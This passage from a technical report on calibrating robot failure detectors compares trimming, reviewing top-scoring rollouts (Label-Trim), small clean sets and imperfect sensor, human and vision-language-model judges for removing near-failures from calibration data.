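Trimming failed when the score could not separate clean points from contaminated ones. In a run with 800 calibration points and 20% contamination, trimming kept 94.2% of the clean points and 94.3% of the contaminated ones. Coverage was 0.875, so the error rate was 12.5%, the limit for an untrimmed set with 20% contamination. Wang then raised contamination to 30% and moved the contaminated inputs away from the clean ones in steps.

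| Distance between the groups | Contaminated points kept | Remaining contamination | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 96% | 30.4% | 14.1% |
| 1 | 88% | 28.4% | 13.7% |
| 2 | 47% | 17.5% | 11.9% |
| 4 | 0.6% | 0.3% | 9.9% |

Even a trimming score that removed half of the contaminated points left a contamination rate of 17.5%.

Another simulation is closer to the case of high-scoring near-failures. Wang corrupted only the outputs, so the contaminated points had ordinary inputs and the trimming score could not distinguish them from clean ones. Without trimming, the error rate at 20% contamination was just 0.02%, but the prediction intervals had become very wide, with their average width rising from 2.7 at 10% contamination to 7.9 at 30%. The equivalent robot failure detector would raise almost no false alarms but detect few failures, and trimming by an uninformative score would not fix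 it.

The census experiment predicted whether people were employed. The clean data came from California, and the contamination came from Texas, New York and Florida. Trimming with each of three standard anomaly scores kept about 95% of both groups and changed coverage by at most 0.0005. This is weak evidence about the value of good trimming, because coverage was already close to its target, and removing exactly the contaminated points would also have changed it little. The experiment does show that a general-purpose anomaly score can fail to separate groups from different places.

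### Choosing a trimming score for a robot

A good trimming score separates near-failures from clean successes and, among the clean successes, is unrelated to the failure score. No published robot study appears to have tested whether candidate scores meet both conditions, so the assessments below are based mostly on how the scores work.

Contact force is a promising criterion for discarding rollouts if the near-failures are collisions. A camera-based failure score may hardly respond to ordinary differences in force, in which case deleting forceful clean successes would distort the threshold very little. Peak force is a better measure than the average over the whole rollout, which would hide short impacts. In simulations by Fan and colleagues, rollouts that exceeded a force limit typically spent less than 2% of their steps above it. Violations involving pushed objects or tilted loads typically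 lasted dozens of steps, so they are easier to find.

Force also depends on the task, so a single cut-off for several tasks could delete most rollouts of a task that requires firm contact, such as pressing a button, and almost none of another. The calibration set would then contain few rollouts comparable to future clean successes at the firm-contact task. In Fan and colleagues' tests, even the policy that broke requirements least often did so in 57% of its successes at turning on a microwave. Using a separate cut-off for each task avoids changing the mix of tasks in the calibration set.

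If the written requirements already forbid forces above a limit, deleting the rollouts that exceed it amounts to relabelling them as failures. This would remove no clean successes, provided the forces are measured accurately.

**Minimum clearance**, the smallest distance between the robot and anything it should not touch, can find near-collisions but not slips. It must exclude the objects the robot is meant to handle, because their clearance is zero during a grasp. In cluttered scenes, the robot passes close to objects even in careful rollouts. If the clutter also makes the scene look unfamiliar, clearance and the failure score will be correlated even among clean successes. Comparing clearances only between rollouts with the same scene layout reduces this problem.

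**Counting retries**, for example by how often the gripper closes, finds recovered slips directly but misses rollouts where the robot knocks over a bottle on its first attempt. If the requirements allow small corrections, many rollouts with retries are clean successes. Those rollouts probably also have high failure scores, because a half-closed gripper and a displaced object look unusual. If 10% of clean successes contain a permitted retry and have the highest scores, deleting all of them would produce the 14.5% worst case.

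**Duration** is available for every rollout and looks very effective at first. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) measured how well various signals identified failures in 500 simulated rollouts, of which 51 failed. Measured by the number of times the policy planned new actions, a randomly chosen failure was longer than a randomly chosen success 99.9% of the time. The other signals, measured over the first five planning steps, scored only 51–60% on the same kind of comparison, where 50% is chance.

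But this does not show that duration separates near-failures from clean successes. Failures averaged 28 planning steps and successes about 13, probably because failed rollouts ran until the time limit. Rollouts labelled as successes finish before then, and a slow one may just have been careful.

Longer rollouts are also likely to have higher failure scores, because a maximum taken over more steps tends to be higher. The link is stronger in the detectors Agia compared, most of which add up the scores from every step so far. If each step of a clean success adds a similar positive amount, the longest rollouts also have the highest totals. Trimming by duration would then delete nearly the same rollouts as trimming by failure score.

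An engineer with some verified clean successes can check the second condition by comparing the failure scores of the successes above the proposed cut-off with the scores of those below it. Wang shows that the distortion, measured in either direction, equals the share of clean successes deleted multiplied by the largest gap between the two groups' cumulative score curves. If trimming deletes 4% of clean successes and the largest gap is 0.5, the distortion is 2 percentage points. The gap is 1 when trimming uses the failure score itself.

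### Choosing the cut-off on the same calibration set

The calibration scores alone cannot show where the cut-off should be. Wang gives an example that can be adapted to a detector whose score is either high or low. Suppose 20% of the labelled successes are near-failures, and half of all labelled successes score high. It could be that half of each group scores high, or that all near-failures score low and 62.5% of clean successes score high. The calibration scores would look the same in both cases, even though the share of clean successes that score high is different.

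Trying several cut-offs on the calibration set and keeping the one that gives the best threshold also favours a cut-off that happened to delete clean successes with high failure scores. With a fixed cut-off, whether a rollout stays depends only on its own trimming score, but when the engineer chooses the cut-off after seeing the results, it also depends on the other rollouts' failure scores.

The false-alarm rate also rises when an engineer tries several trimming scores and keeps the lowest resulting threshold. Suppose all 199 calibration rollouts are clean, and the engineer has ten trimming scores that are unrelated to the failure score and to one another. Using any one of them, chosen in advance, to delete 20 rollouts gives a false-alarm rate of 5%. If the engineer tries all ten and keeps the lowest threshold, hoping to catch more failures, the average rate rises to about 5.9%.

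Wang's correction covers any choice from a list of m cut-offs that the engineer fixed beforehand. If trimming leaves N rollouts, it adds

√(ln(2m/β) / (2N))

to the bound on the false-alarm rate, where β is the probability that the bound fails. For ten cut-offs, 179 remaining rollouts and β = 5%, the addition is 12.9 percentage points, far too much for a 5% target. Reducing it to one point would take about 30,000 rollouts. Part of the addition has nothing to do with choosing, because this bound covers the particular threshold that the engineer obtains instead of an average over calibration sets. Even a single cut-off would add 10.2 points.

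The correction also works for a fixed list of trimming scores, each with its own cut-off. It does not cover an anomaly score trained on the calibration set, such as a model that learns which of the 199 rollouts look unusual.

A cut-off chosen without using the calibration set avoids the extra correction. The engineer can base it on a physical limit, or choose it using separate rollouts and then apply it unchanged. If those separate rollouts are verified clean successes, it may be better to calibrate on them directly, provided there are enough to give a finite threshold.

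## Reviewing the highest-scoring rollouts and removing confirmed near-failures

Blind trimming raises the false-alarm rate because it deletes clean successes along with the near-failures. An engineer can avoid this by watching the suspicious recordings and deleting only those that break the written requirements. Bashari and colleagues turned this idea into a method called Label-Trim and proved a limit on its false-alarm rate.

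### How Label-Trim works

The method was designed for outlier detection in general. For a robot failure detector with a constant threshold, it has five steps.

1. Sort the n labelled successes by their maximum failure score.
2. Take the m rollouts with the highest scores, where m is a review budget fixed in advance.
3. Have a reviewer judge each of these m rollouts against the written requirements.
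4. Delete the rollouts that the reviewer confirms as near-failures or false successes. Keep every other rollout, including the reviewed ones that turned out to be clean.
5. Count the n′ rollouts that remain, compute the rank k = ⌈(1−α)(n′+1)⌉, and use the k-th smallest remaining maximum as the threshold.

The second half of step 4 keeps high-scoring rollouts that the reviewer finds clean, even though they look like poor examples of normal behaviour. About 5% of clean successes should score above a threshold with a 5% target, so removing them from the calibration set makes the threshold too low. Suppose all 199 rollouts are clean and a reviewer watches the top ten. If the engineer keeps them, the threshold stays at the 190th smallest maximum and the false-alarm rate at 5%. If the engineer discards them, the threshold falls to the 181st and the false-alarm rate rises to 19/200, or 9.5%.

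Bashari and colleagues advise treating uncertain cases as inliers, which here means keeping a rollout in the set when its recording is hard to judge. Because the rollout has a high score, keeping it can raise the threshold but not lower it. The detector may therefore miss more failures, but it will not raise more false alarms.

### Ten reviews and twenty reviews in the 199-rollout example

Suppose again that 20 of the 199 rollouts are near-failures and have the 20 highest scores. Without a review, no clean success triggers an alarm, and a new near-failure has a 48% chance of triggering one.

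A reviewer who watches the ten highest-scoring rollouts finds that all are near-failures. Removing them leaves 189 rollouts, 179 of them clean, and the threshold moves to rank ⌈0.95 × 190⌉ = 181. The clean successes fill ranks 1 to 179, so the threshold is still a near-failure's score, the second lowest of the original 20. A new near-failure exceeds it with probability 19/21, or about 90%. The false-alarm rate remains zero.

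After 12 reviews, the threshold first falls to the highest score among the clean successes, and the false-alarm rate is 1/180, or 0.6%. After 20 reviews, only the 179 clean successes remain, so the threshold returns to its clean value, with a 5% false-alarm rate.

Ten reviews is also the most that Bashari and colleagues' theorem allows for this set.

### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 3.1 requires

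m ≤ α(n+1).

With n = 199 and α = 0.05, the limit is ten. Let n₀ be the number of clean successes, R the number of near-failures left after the review, and d′ the share of those R that score above the new threshold. For a new clean success, the theorem then gives

false-alarm rate ≤ α + 1/(n₀+1) − E[R(d′ − α)] / (n₀+1),

where E is the average over calibration sets.

The first term is the target. The second is the penalty for reviewing only some of the rollouts, and it shrinks as the number of clean successes grows, from 0.56 percentage points with 179 to 0.04 with 2,425. The third is the correction from Lemma 2.2, applied to the near-failures that remain after the review.

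After ten reviews in the example, R is 10 and eight of those ten lie above the threshold. The bound is therefore 0.05 + 1/180 − (10/180) × 0.75, or 1.4%, compared with a true rate of zero.

The second term comes from comparing the real review with an imaginary one in which the new clean success joins the list beforehand and the reviewer watches m+1 rollouts instead of m. In the imaginary review, the new rollout is treated exactly like the other clean successes and is equally likely to hold any of their n₀+1 places. Counting places gives the first and third terms. The real review may miss one near-failure that the imaginary review finds, and this difference adds at most 1/(n₀+1).

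The comparison relies on the condition on m. The alarm region contains α(n+1) places, so the condition limits the review to rollouts at or above the old threshold. Within that range, finding one more near-failure cannot put the imaginary threshold above the real one, so if the real detector raises an alarm on the new rollout, the imaginary one does too. Removing a near-failure from further down the list can raise the threshold, and then this step of the proof no longer holds.

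The theorem does not guarantee a false-alarm rate of α, because the third term raises the bound when fewer than a fraction α of the remaining near-failures exceed the threshold. Label-Trim makes this more likely because it removes high-scoring near-failures and leaves lower-scoring ones. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) describes the same exception in particle physics, where low-scoring signal events can enter the background reference.

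A simple count limits the damage for any review budget. Label-Trim never deletes a clean success, so a new clean success is equally likely to hold any of the n₀+1 places among the clean ones. To trigger an alarm, it must be within the top α(n′+1) places of the remaining list, and therefore within at least as high a place among the clean successes alone. Since n′ cannot exceed n,

false-alarm rate ≤ α(n+1) / (n₀+1).

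In the 199-rollout example, this limit is 10/180, or 5.6%, regardless of how many rollouts the reviewer watches or how the reviewer chooses them. An untreated set has the same worst case. A review with correct verdicts can remove the safety margin that high-scoring near-failures had provided, but it cannot raise the rate above that limit.

| Scores of the 20 near-failures | False-alarm rate without review | After reviewing the top 10 | After reviewing the top 20 |
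|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 highest | 0% | 0% | 5.0% |
| Ten highest, ten lowest | 0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Distributed like clean successes | 5.0% | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| The 20 lowest | 5.6% | 5.6% | 5.6% |

Deleting the 20 highest-scoring rollouts without review gave rates of up to 16.1% for the same four arrangements. The review finds near-failures only among the highest-scoring rollouts, so the ones it misses score lower, as a group, than the clean successes. This causes the small excess in the third row. In the last row, the reviewer finds nothing to delete.

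### The experiments

Bashari and colleagues tested the method on nine datasets, none involving robots. Three are tables: sensor readings from the space shuttle, credit-card transactions and network connections (KDDCup99). The other six consist of images. Their inliers, which correspond to clean successes, all came from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Their outliers came from a different collection in each dataset, such as handwritten digits, house numbers or textures.

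The calibration sets had 2,500 points for the tabular data and 3,000 for the images. The researchers contaminated the training data at the same rate as the calibration data, so the score had learned from some outliers too. They repeated every comparison on 100 random splits of the data, each with 950 inliers and 50 outliers for testing, and compared five methods:

- The untreated method calibrates on the whole contaminated set.
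- The oracle calibrates on the inliers only, which requires knowing every label.
- Blind trimming deletes as many of the highest-scoring points as there are outliers in the set.
- Label-Trim reviews the 50 highest-scoring points.
- The small clean set comes from reviewing 50 randomly chosen points and calibrating only on the inliers among them.

The next table gives averages over the six image datasets for a target false-alarm rate of 1%. Each cell shows the measured false-alarm rate, then the detection rate divided by that of the untreated method.

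| Method | 1% contamination | 3% contamination | 5% contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.8%, 1.00 | 0.5%, 1.00 | 0.4%, 1.00 |
| Oracle | 1.0%, 1.17 | 1.0%, 1.55 | 0.9%, 1.96 |
| Blind trimming | 1.7%, 1.66 | 2.7%, 2.79 | 3.6%, 4.16 |
| Label-Trim | 1.0%, 1.17 | 1.0%, 1.52 | 0.8%, 1.79 |
| Small clean set | 0%, 0 | 0%, 0 | 0%, 0 |

At 3% contamination, Label-Trim raised the false-alarm rate from 0.5% back to its 1% target, while blind trimming overshot to 2.7% even though it was given the exact number of outliers. Blind trimming had the highest detection rates only because it raised more alarms, both true and false.

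The multiples make the gains look larger than they are. At 3% contamination, the untreated method caught 12% to 21% of outliers, depending on the dataset, and Label-Trim caught 17% to 34%. These are hard detection problems with a strict target, and Label-Trim still missed most outliers.

Reviewing 50 rollouts was enough to nearly match the oracle, even though the set contained 90 outliers. With a 1% target, only about 30 of the 3,000 scores lie in the alarm region. Removing outliers from that region matters most, because those with lower scores have little influence on the threshold.

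With a target of 3%, the alarm region is three times as large, and 50 reviews no longer cover it.

| Method | 1% contamination | 3% contamination | 5% contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 2.7%, 1.00 | 1.9%, 1.00 | 1.5%, 1.00 |
| Oracle | 3.0%, 1.06 | 2.9%, 1.24 | 3.0%, 1.45 |
| Blind trimming | 3.5%, 1.15 | 4.3%, 1.49 | 5.2%, 1.88 |
| Label-Trim | 2.9%, 1.04 | 2.5%, 1.14 | 2.1%, 1.22 |
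| Small clean set | 2.0%, 0.71 | 2.0%, 0.87 | 2.1%, 1.03 |

At 5% contamination, Label-Trim recovered about half of the detections that the untreated method lost relative to the oracle. At a target of 2%, the results were in between, and Label-Trim's false-alarm rates were 2.0%, 1.7% and 1.4%.

The tabular data showed the same pattern. On the shuttle data, with 3% contamination and a 2% target, 40 to 50 reviews gave almost the same detection rate as the oracle. Label-Trim fell further behind the oracle as contamination increased, partly because a score trained on more outliers separates them less well, so fewer appear at the top of the list. Using a weaker score had a similar effect. The false-alarm rate stayed under control, but the reviewers' list was less useful and the detection rate fell.

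Bashari and colleagues also made the outliers harder to find by selecting ones with scores closer to those of the inliers, which is the nearest they came to testing near-failures with ordinary scores. Label-Trim still controlled false alarms and caught more outliers than the untreated method. It also controlled false alarms when the outliers in the test data were harder to recognise than those in the calibration set, and when contamination rose to 15%.

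The theorem does not cover all of these results. Fifty reviews satisfy its condition for targets of 2% and 3%, but for a 1% target the condition allows only 30 reviews of the image data and 25 of the tabular data. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the best-known result, the return from 0.5% to 1.0%. For the tabular data with a 2% target, the limit is 50 reviews, but the false-alarm rate stayed at or below the target in tests with up to 100.

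For larger budgets, there is experimental evidence that the rate stays near α, and counting places proves the weaker limit α(n+1)/(n₀+1). With 3% contamination, that limit is only 3% above the target in relative terms, for example 2.06% instead of 2%. The gap becomes a concern at the contamination rates measured for robots, which were mostly well above those in the experiments.

### How many rollouts to review

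When the target is 5%, the theorem allows about one review for every 20 rollouts, so one for a set of 19 and two for a set of 39. This limit makes little sense for a physical robot, because watching 30 one-minute recordings takes half an hour, probably less time than resetting the scenes took.

For a calibration set with tens of rollouts, the engineer should review all of them. Once the near-failures are removed, the set contains only clean successes, and the ordinary ranking argument applies regardless of how near-failures score. However, the review may leave too few rollouts for a finite threshold. A 5% target requires at least 19 clean successes, but if the contamination rate is 15%, only about 16 of 19 labelled successes will be clean. Recording 26 gives a 97% chance of having at least 19 clean ones. The engineer can also keep recording and reviewing until the set contains 19 clean successes,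 because the decision to stop does not depend on the failure scores.

Selective review saves enough effort to be worthwhile once there are hundreds of rollouts. But how much it can achieve depends on the contamination rate, as the invented example with normally distributed scores shows. The table assumes a large calibration set and a 5% target, so the theorem applies to a review of the top 5%.

| Contamination rate ε | Rollouts reviewed | Clean successes flagged | Failures flagged |
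|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 1.2% | 77% |
| 10% | Top 5% | 3.4% | 88% |
| 10% | Top 11% | 5.2% | 92% |
| 10% | All | 5.0% | 91% |
| 45% | None | 0.06% | 41% |
| 45% | Top 5% | 0.3% | 58% |
| 45% | Top 34% | 6.3% | 93% |
| 45% | All | 5.0% | 91% |

At 10% contamination, a review within the theorem's limit recovers most of the lost detections. At 45%, roughly the rate in the simulated kitchen tasks, it recovers about a third of them. Reviewing a third of the set makes the threshold too low, because it removes every near-failure above the threshold but leaves the many below it. The false-alarm rate then rises above 5% and returns to that level only as the reviewer works through the rest of the list.

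An engineer who stops the review partway can correct for the remaining contamination by using the stricter level α(1−ε′) in step 5, where ε′ is an upper limit on that contamination. The engineer can get this limit by reviewing a random sample of the rollouts below the cut-off.

A time-varying band needs two reviews. The engineer can sort group B, which sets the width of the band, by largest scaled deviation and review it from the top. Near-failures in group A distort the mean curve and the scale but don't appear in that ranking, so the engineer should review every rollout in group A, independently of group B.

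Reviewing only the highest-scoring rollouts also depends on near-failures receiving high scores, and they may not if the detector has learned to treat them as normal. Finding few near-failures among the highest-scoring rollouts therefore does not show that the rest of the set is free of them.

### Spending the same reviews on a small clean set

The engineer can instead review 50 randomly chosen rollouts and calibrate only on the clean ones. This small clean set keeps the exact guarantee regardless of how near-failures score, and the reviews also provide an estimate of the contamination rate.

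Its weakness is coarse conformal p-values. With n clean rollouts, none can be smaller than 1/(n+1), which is why the detector calibrated on the small clean set never raised an alarm in the first table of results. A 2% false-alarm target requires at least 49 clean rollouts, and 50 rollouts drawn at random from a set with 5% contamination include that many only 28% of the time. In the other 72% of cases, the threshold is infinite. As a result, the measured false-alarm rate was 0.6%, and the detection rate was 0.41 times the untreated method's.

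The small clean set's other weakness is that its false-alarm rate varies widely between splits. On the network data, it sometimes caught more outliers on average than the oracle, but only because of this variation. At a 5% target, the false-alarm rate has a standard deviation of about 3.3 percentage points with 40 clean rollouts, compared with 1.5 with 199.

Robot failure detection often involves looser targets and far more contamination than these datasets do, which changes the comparison. The invented example has 999 labelled successes, a 5% target and 50 reviews, the most the theorem allows.

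| Contamination rate ε | Failures flagged after Label-Trim | Failures flagged with a small clean set |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 91% | 86% |
| 10% | 88% | 87% |
| 45% | 58% | About 81% |

Label-Trim is the better use of 50 reviews when near-failures are rare. When they make up 10% of the calibration set, it works almost as well as a threshold set on the small clean set from a random sample. At 45%, the threshold from the small clean set catches many more failures, because Label-Trim can remove at most 50 of about 450 near-failures. An engineer who does not know the contamination rate could start with the random sample, which gives an estimate of that rate and a usable threshold.

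*General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (Bashari, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to combine a small clean set with a large set of doubtful quality. The engineer computes three thresholds: one from the clean set at level α, one from the clean set at a slightly looser level α + δ, and one from both sets together at level α. The detector uses the combined threshold if it lies between the two clean ones, and otherwise uses the nearer of those two. The false-alarm rate then cannot exceed α + δ, even if the large set is useless.

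This could help with the smallest robot sets. With fifteen clean rollouts, the threshold is infinite at a 5% target false-alarm rate, but at 7% it equals their highest score. The combined threshold then applies whenever it is above that score, and the false-alarm rate is at most 7%. The clean rollouts have to come from a random sample or a complete review. Rollouts confirmed clean in a review of only the top scores are unsuitable because their scores are unusually high.

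In one experiment, the researchers blindly trimmed the top 2.5% of a set of 2,500 points with 5% contamination, then combined the rest with 100 clean points. They tested points in batches and counted any batch with a false alarm as an error. At equal error rates on the shuttle data, the combined set detected more outliers than the clean set alone and came close to the oracle.

### What to do with the confirmed near-failures

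Rollouts confirmed as near-failures no longer belong in the calibration set. The engineer can drop them, treat them as failures or keep them as a third class, and the choice affects the guarantee that calibration provides.

If the engineer drops the confirmed near-failures, the guarantee covers only clean successes. A new clean success triggers an alarm with probability at most α, or slightly more after a partial review. The guarantee sets neither a minimum nor a maximum alarm rate for near-failures, so the operator should expect more interruptions than α suggests. In the invented example, a threshold calibrated on clean successes flags 5% of clean successes and 64% of near-failures. If 15% of the labelled successes are near-failures, 14% of all labelled successes will trigger an alarm. Someone who checks the detector against the original success labels will see nearly three times the target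 alarm rate and may think the calibration failed.

Treating near-failures as failures gives the engineer more examples for training a score that learns from both successes and failures. After a complete review, the false-alarm guarantee for clean successes still holds if the engineer recomputes the clean rollouts' scores with the new model and none of those rollouts was used for training. After a partial review, the guarantee may no longer hold, because the clean rollouts' failure scores helped determine which near-failures the reviewer found. The engineer can avoid this problem by using separate rollouts for training.

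Merging the two groups also makes the detection rate depend on their proportions. The detector in the invented example catches 91% of failures and 64% of near-failures. On a test set with equal numbers of each, its detection rate would be about 78%, which describes neither group, and adding more near-failures would lower the figure without any change in the detector. Similarly, a limit on missed detections calibrated on the merged group holds only for that group's mix of failures and near-failures.

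With a third class, each class can have its own error limit. Suppose a complete review of the 199 rollouts finds 20 near-failures, and the operator wants the detector to miss at most 10% of them. The second-lowest of their 20 scores can serve as the near-failure threshold, because a new near-failure scores at or below it with probability 2/21, or 9.5%. If this threshold is above the one calibrated on clean successes, a single alarm can meet both limits. If it is below, the score does not separate the groups well enough, and the operator has to accept more false alarms or more missed near-failures. The engineer could also use two alarms, one at the lower threshold to alert a person to check the robot and one at the higher threshold to stop it.

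Setting a limit of this kind requires a representative sample of near-failures. A partial review finds the highest-scoring ones, which makes the detector look better at catching near-failures than it is. A limit of 5% also requires at least 19 near-failures. *General Synthetic-Powered Inference* reports an experiment below this minimum, in which standard conformal prediction had only 15 real images per class and a 95% target for each class. It returned sets too large to be informative.

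Realistic appearance is a poor test of whether simulated near-failures could fill the gap. In the same experiment, computer-generated pictures of Siberian huskies looked convincing, but prediction sets calibrated on them alone contained the right label only 60% of the time.

Keeping near-failures as a third class has little downside, even when there are too few of them to set a separate limit. The false-alarm guarantee is the same as if the engineer had dropped them, and the recordings remain available for testing the detector or for use if the written requirements change later.

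## Relabelling with sensors, cameras and other imperfect judges

The reviews described so far, including Label-Trim, assume that the judge is correct. In practice, the judge may be a person watching video, a program reading sensor logs or a model comparing images with an instruction, and all of them make mistakes. Near-failures and false successes that the judge misses still contaminate the calibration set, and mistakenly removing clean successes can lower the threshold and cause more false alarms, as blind trimming does.

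### What each kind of evidence leaves out

No judge can find an event that left no trace in the evidence. The table gives examples of what each judge can miss.

| Judge's evidence | Recoveries | Harm on the way to the goal | False successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint positions and velocities | A slip that hardly changes the arm's motion | A light object pushed aside | A part resting just off target |
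| Contact forces | A slip without an impact | A tilted cup or a near-collision | An object released gently in the wrong place |
| Image of the final state | Almost all of them | A hard knock that moved nothing | A gap of a few millimetres |
| Full video | A slip hidden behind the gripper | Excessive force | A plug that looks seated but is loose |
| Human score for overall quality | A single drop that the rubric tolerates | A single collision that the rubric tolerates | Small placement errors |
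| Vision-language model given a few frames | A slip between two frames | Brief contact | Slight misalignment |

A final image takes little storage and is often enough to find a false success. But finding near-failures requires a record of the whole rollout, because a packet of butter that slipped on its way to the box looks the same in the final image as one that didn't.

### Finding false successes with joint data and final images

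*How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (Bedi, 2026) measured how well two of these sources expose false successes in two simulated tasks, in which a two-armed robot transferred a cube or inserted a peg into a socket. A scripted controller moved the arms, and random changes to the objects' position, angle and friction made some attempts fail. For each task, Bedi kept 500 rollouts that a simple check on the joint data had flagged as successful. The simulator's record of the objects' true positions showed that 159 of the insertions and 238 of the transfers were false successes.

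Bedi then trained two classifiers to tell the true successes from the false ones. One used 39 statistics of the joint velocities over the whole rollout. The other used the object's horizontal position, vertical position and visible area in the final camera image. The table shows the results on 150 held-out rollouts per task.

| Task | Evidence | False successes caught | True successes wrongly rejected |
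|---|---|---|---|
| Peg insertion | Joint data | 65% | 19% |
| Peg insertion | Final image | 94% | 1% |
| Cube transfer | Joint data | 97% | 3% |
| Cube transfer | Final image | 99% | 1% |

Joint data worked well for cube transfer because the failures changed the load on the arm. Bedi regards these as ordinary failures that a loose check had counted as successes. Insertion is the better test for failures that barely affect the arm's motion.

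Bedi warns that the joint-data results are optimistic. The simulator added no sensor noise. Over the first 100 steps of cube transfer, the average velocity measure was 0.860 for true successes and 0.861 for false ones, a difference that noise in a real robot's sensors would hide. The gap was about 4% over the next 100 steps, so some of the signal might remain detectable. The scripted controller also steered towards the peg's true position, so the arm's path contained clues about the outcome that a learned policy's path might not.

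The study used one random seed. The insertion test set had only 48 false successes, so the 95% confidence interval for the 65% catch rate runs from about 50% to 77%. The image classifier's task was also easy, because it could find the object by its colour.

These results concern false successes, not near-failures. A rollout in which the robot dropped the peg, picked it up again and seated it properly would have counted as a true success under Bedi's labels, so the study doesn't show how many near-failures either classifier would detect.

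### How judge errors affect the false-alarm rate

Suppose 10% of a calibration set are false successes (ε = 0.10) and a judge makes errors at Bedi's insertion rates. With joint data, the judge keeps 35.4% of the false successes and 81.4% of the clean ones. The formula for remaining contamination then gives

0.10 × 0.354 / (0.90 × 0.814 + 0.10 × 0.354) = 4.6%.

With final images, the remaining contamination is 0.7%.

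Removing clean successes by mistake can do more damage than the contamination did. The joint-data judge removes 19% of them. If those are the ones with the highest failure scores, a detector calibrated for a 5% false-alarm rate would have a rate of 1 − 0.95 × 0.814, or about 23%. Even if all the remaining false successes scored above the threshold, the rate would be about 19%. Calibrating on the same set without relabelling could not have produced a rate above 5.6%.

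For the final-image judge, the worst-case false-alarm rate is about 6%, but that figure is based on one wrong rejection among 102 true successes. The confidence interval for the wrong-rejection rate extends to about 5%, which would raise the worst-case false-alarm rate to about 10%.

As with trimming, wrong rejections raise the false-alarm rate only if they fall disproportionately on rollouts with high failure scores. The risk is greatest when the judge and the failure detector respond to the same things. For example, *Shades of Success* (Genua, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) scores a rollout by how far the relative positions of the objects and gripper stray from those in successful demonstrations. The paper points out that this method would also penalise a valid strategy missing from the demonstrations. A failure score that measures unfamiliarity would probably be high for the same rollouts,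 so the judge would tend to remove clean successes with high failure scores.

A person can prevent this by confirming every removal. In a set of 199 rollouts with 10% contamination, the joint-data judge would reject about 46, so the person would watch only those. If the person restores every clean rollout, the remaining contamination is 3.8% and the false-alarm rate cannot exceed about 5.2%. With a judge that uses final images, the person would watch about 20 rollouts, and the remaining contamination would be 0.7%.

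### How closely people agree

People usually agree on whether a robot met its goal. In *PROVE*, Lyu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had people label 6,500 simulated kitchen rollouts using the instruction, an image of the starting scene and images from the end of the rollout. A second person relabelled 1,000 of them and gave the same label 95.4% of the time.

These labels also show how unreliable a simulator's success check can be. The check passed 2,975 of the rollouts, but people judged 611 of those (21%) to be failures. In one case, a mug lay on its side under the coffee dispenser. Fan and colleagues used the simulator's success checks unchanged when they counted unsafe successes on kitchen tasks from the same collection, so the true contamination there may be higher than they reported.

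People agree less on how well a robot performed a task. Genua and colleagues asked 15 people to score 105 simulated rollouts from 1 to 5 without knowing which policy had produced them. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between rollouts. For a single rater, it was 0.82 across all rollouts but 0.58 across the 81 successful ones. The lower figure is more relevant to a calibration set, which contains only rollouts labelled as successes. Averaging all 15 ratings raised the correlation for successful rollouts to 0.95, and the standard formula for averaged ratings gives about 0.81 for three raters.

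Several other studies report high agreement between raters on sets that mix successes and failures. In *BOT-Scale* (Xue, Chen and colleagues, 2026), eight people rated 800 simulated rollouts, 63% of them successful, with a single-rater correlation of 0.82. In *Eval-Actions* (2026), ten experts scored videos of real robots, with a single-rater intraclass correlation of 0.88. These experts knew whether the robot had completed the task, which probably brought their scores closer together. In *R2S-Eval* (2026), three people chose the better of two rollouts and were unanimous on about 79% of 400 pairs. Only a third of those pairs compared two successes.

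Specific criteria seem to help graders agree. In *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots*, Valle, Lu and colleagues (2025) had two engineers grade 908 successful simulated rollouts as high, medium or low quality. The written criteria for each task covered drops, collisions, retries and hesitation. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.85, and a third person settled the disagreements. About a third of the rollouts were low quality. The engineers also found 79 rollouts that the simulator had wrongly counted as successes, some because the object was already at its destination when the rollout began.

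But a quality grade does not show whether a rollout was a clean success. For one task, the criteria allowed a medium-quality rollout to include a collision or a drop, either of which could make it a near-failure. A slow, hesitant rollout could get a low grade without doing any harm. Valle and colleagues also found that the grades correlated moderately or strongly with unsteadiness in the policy's commands for most combinations of policy and task. Some failure scores measure similar unsteadiness, so removing every low-quality rollout could remove many clean successes with high failure scores.

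Even attentive people miss small errors. In Genua and colleagues' tests on a physical robot, all 360 demonstrations of two tasks passed visual inspection, but measurements of the objects' positions showed that 13 had not met the success criteria, for example because a cube was misaligned with the one below it.

### Vision-language models as judges

An engineer can give a vision-language model frames from a rollout and ask whether the robot completed the task. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 such judges on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. The best had a balanced accuracy of 77%, where guessing would score 50%. On assembly tasks that depend on precise contact, none exceeded 60%. One model's explanations showed that it tended to assume success when the evidence was ambiguous. Cropping the images to the part of the scene that decides the outcome raised the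 best judge's score by 2.3 percentage points.

Newer models still make mistakes. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on four frames from each rollout. Their balanced accuracy was 92–93% on one low-cost robot arm but only 74–79% on rollouts from eight other combinations of laboratory, robot and camera setup. Chen's own model, also called RoboJev, was trained for this task. It scored 95% on the low-cost arm, which was in its training data, and 78% on the others. Accuracy on a published test set is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on a new robot.

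Judges can also differ in the direction of their errors. The judge in *OSCAR* (2026) rejected 90% of 50 real failures but accepted only 66% of 50 real successes. At that rate, it would remove about a third of the clean successes from a calibration set.

How an engineer questions the model can matter as much as which model they choose. When Lyu and colleagues showed GPT-6.1 Sol the instruction and the final frames, it accepted 14.5% of failures and rejected 13.4% of successes. Their method, PROVE, has a model write the conditions for success from the instruction, the starting scene, a picture of the object and a generated image of the goal, before it receives any images of the outcome. The model then checks each condition against the final frames. With PROVE, GPT-6.1 Sol accepted 5.8% of failures and rejected 1.2% of successes.

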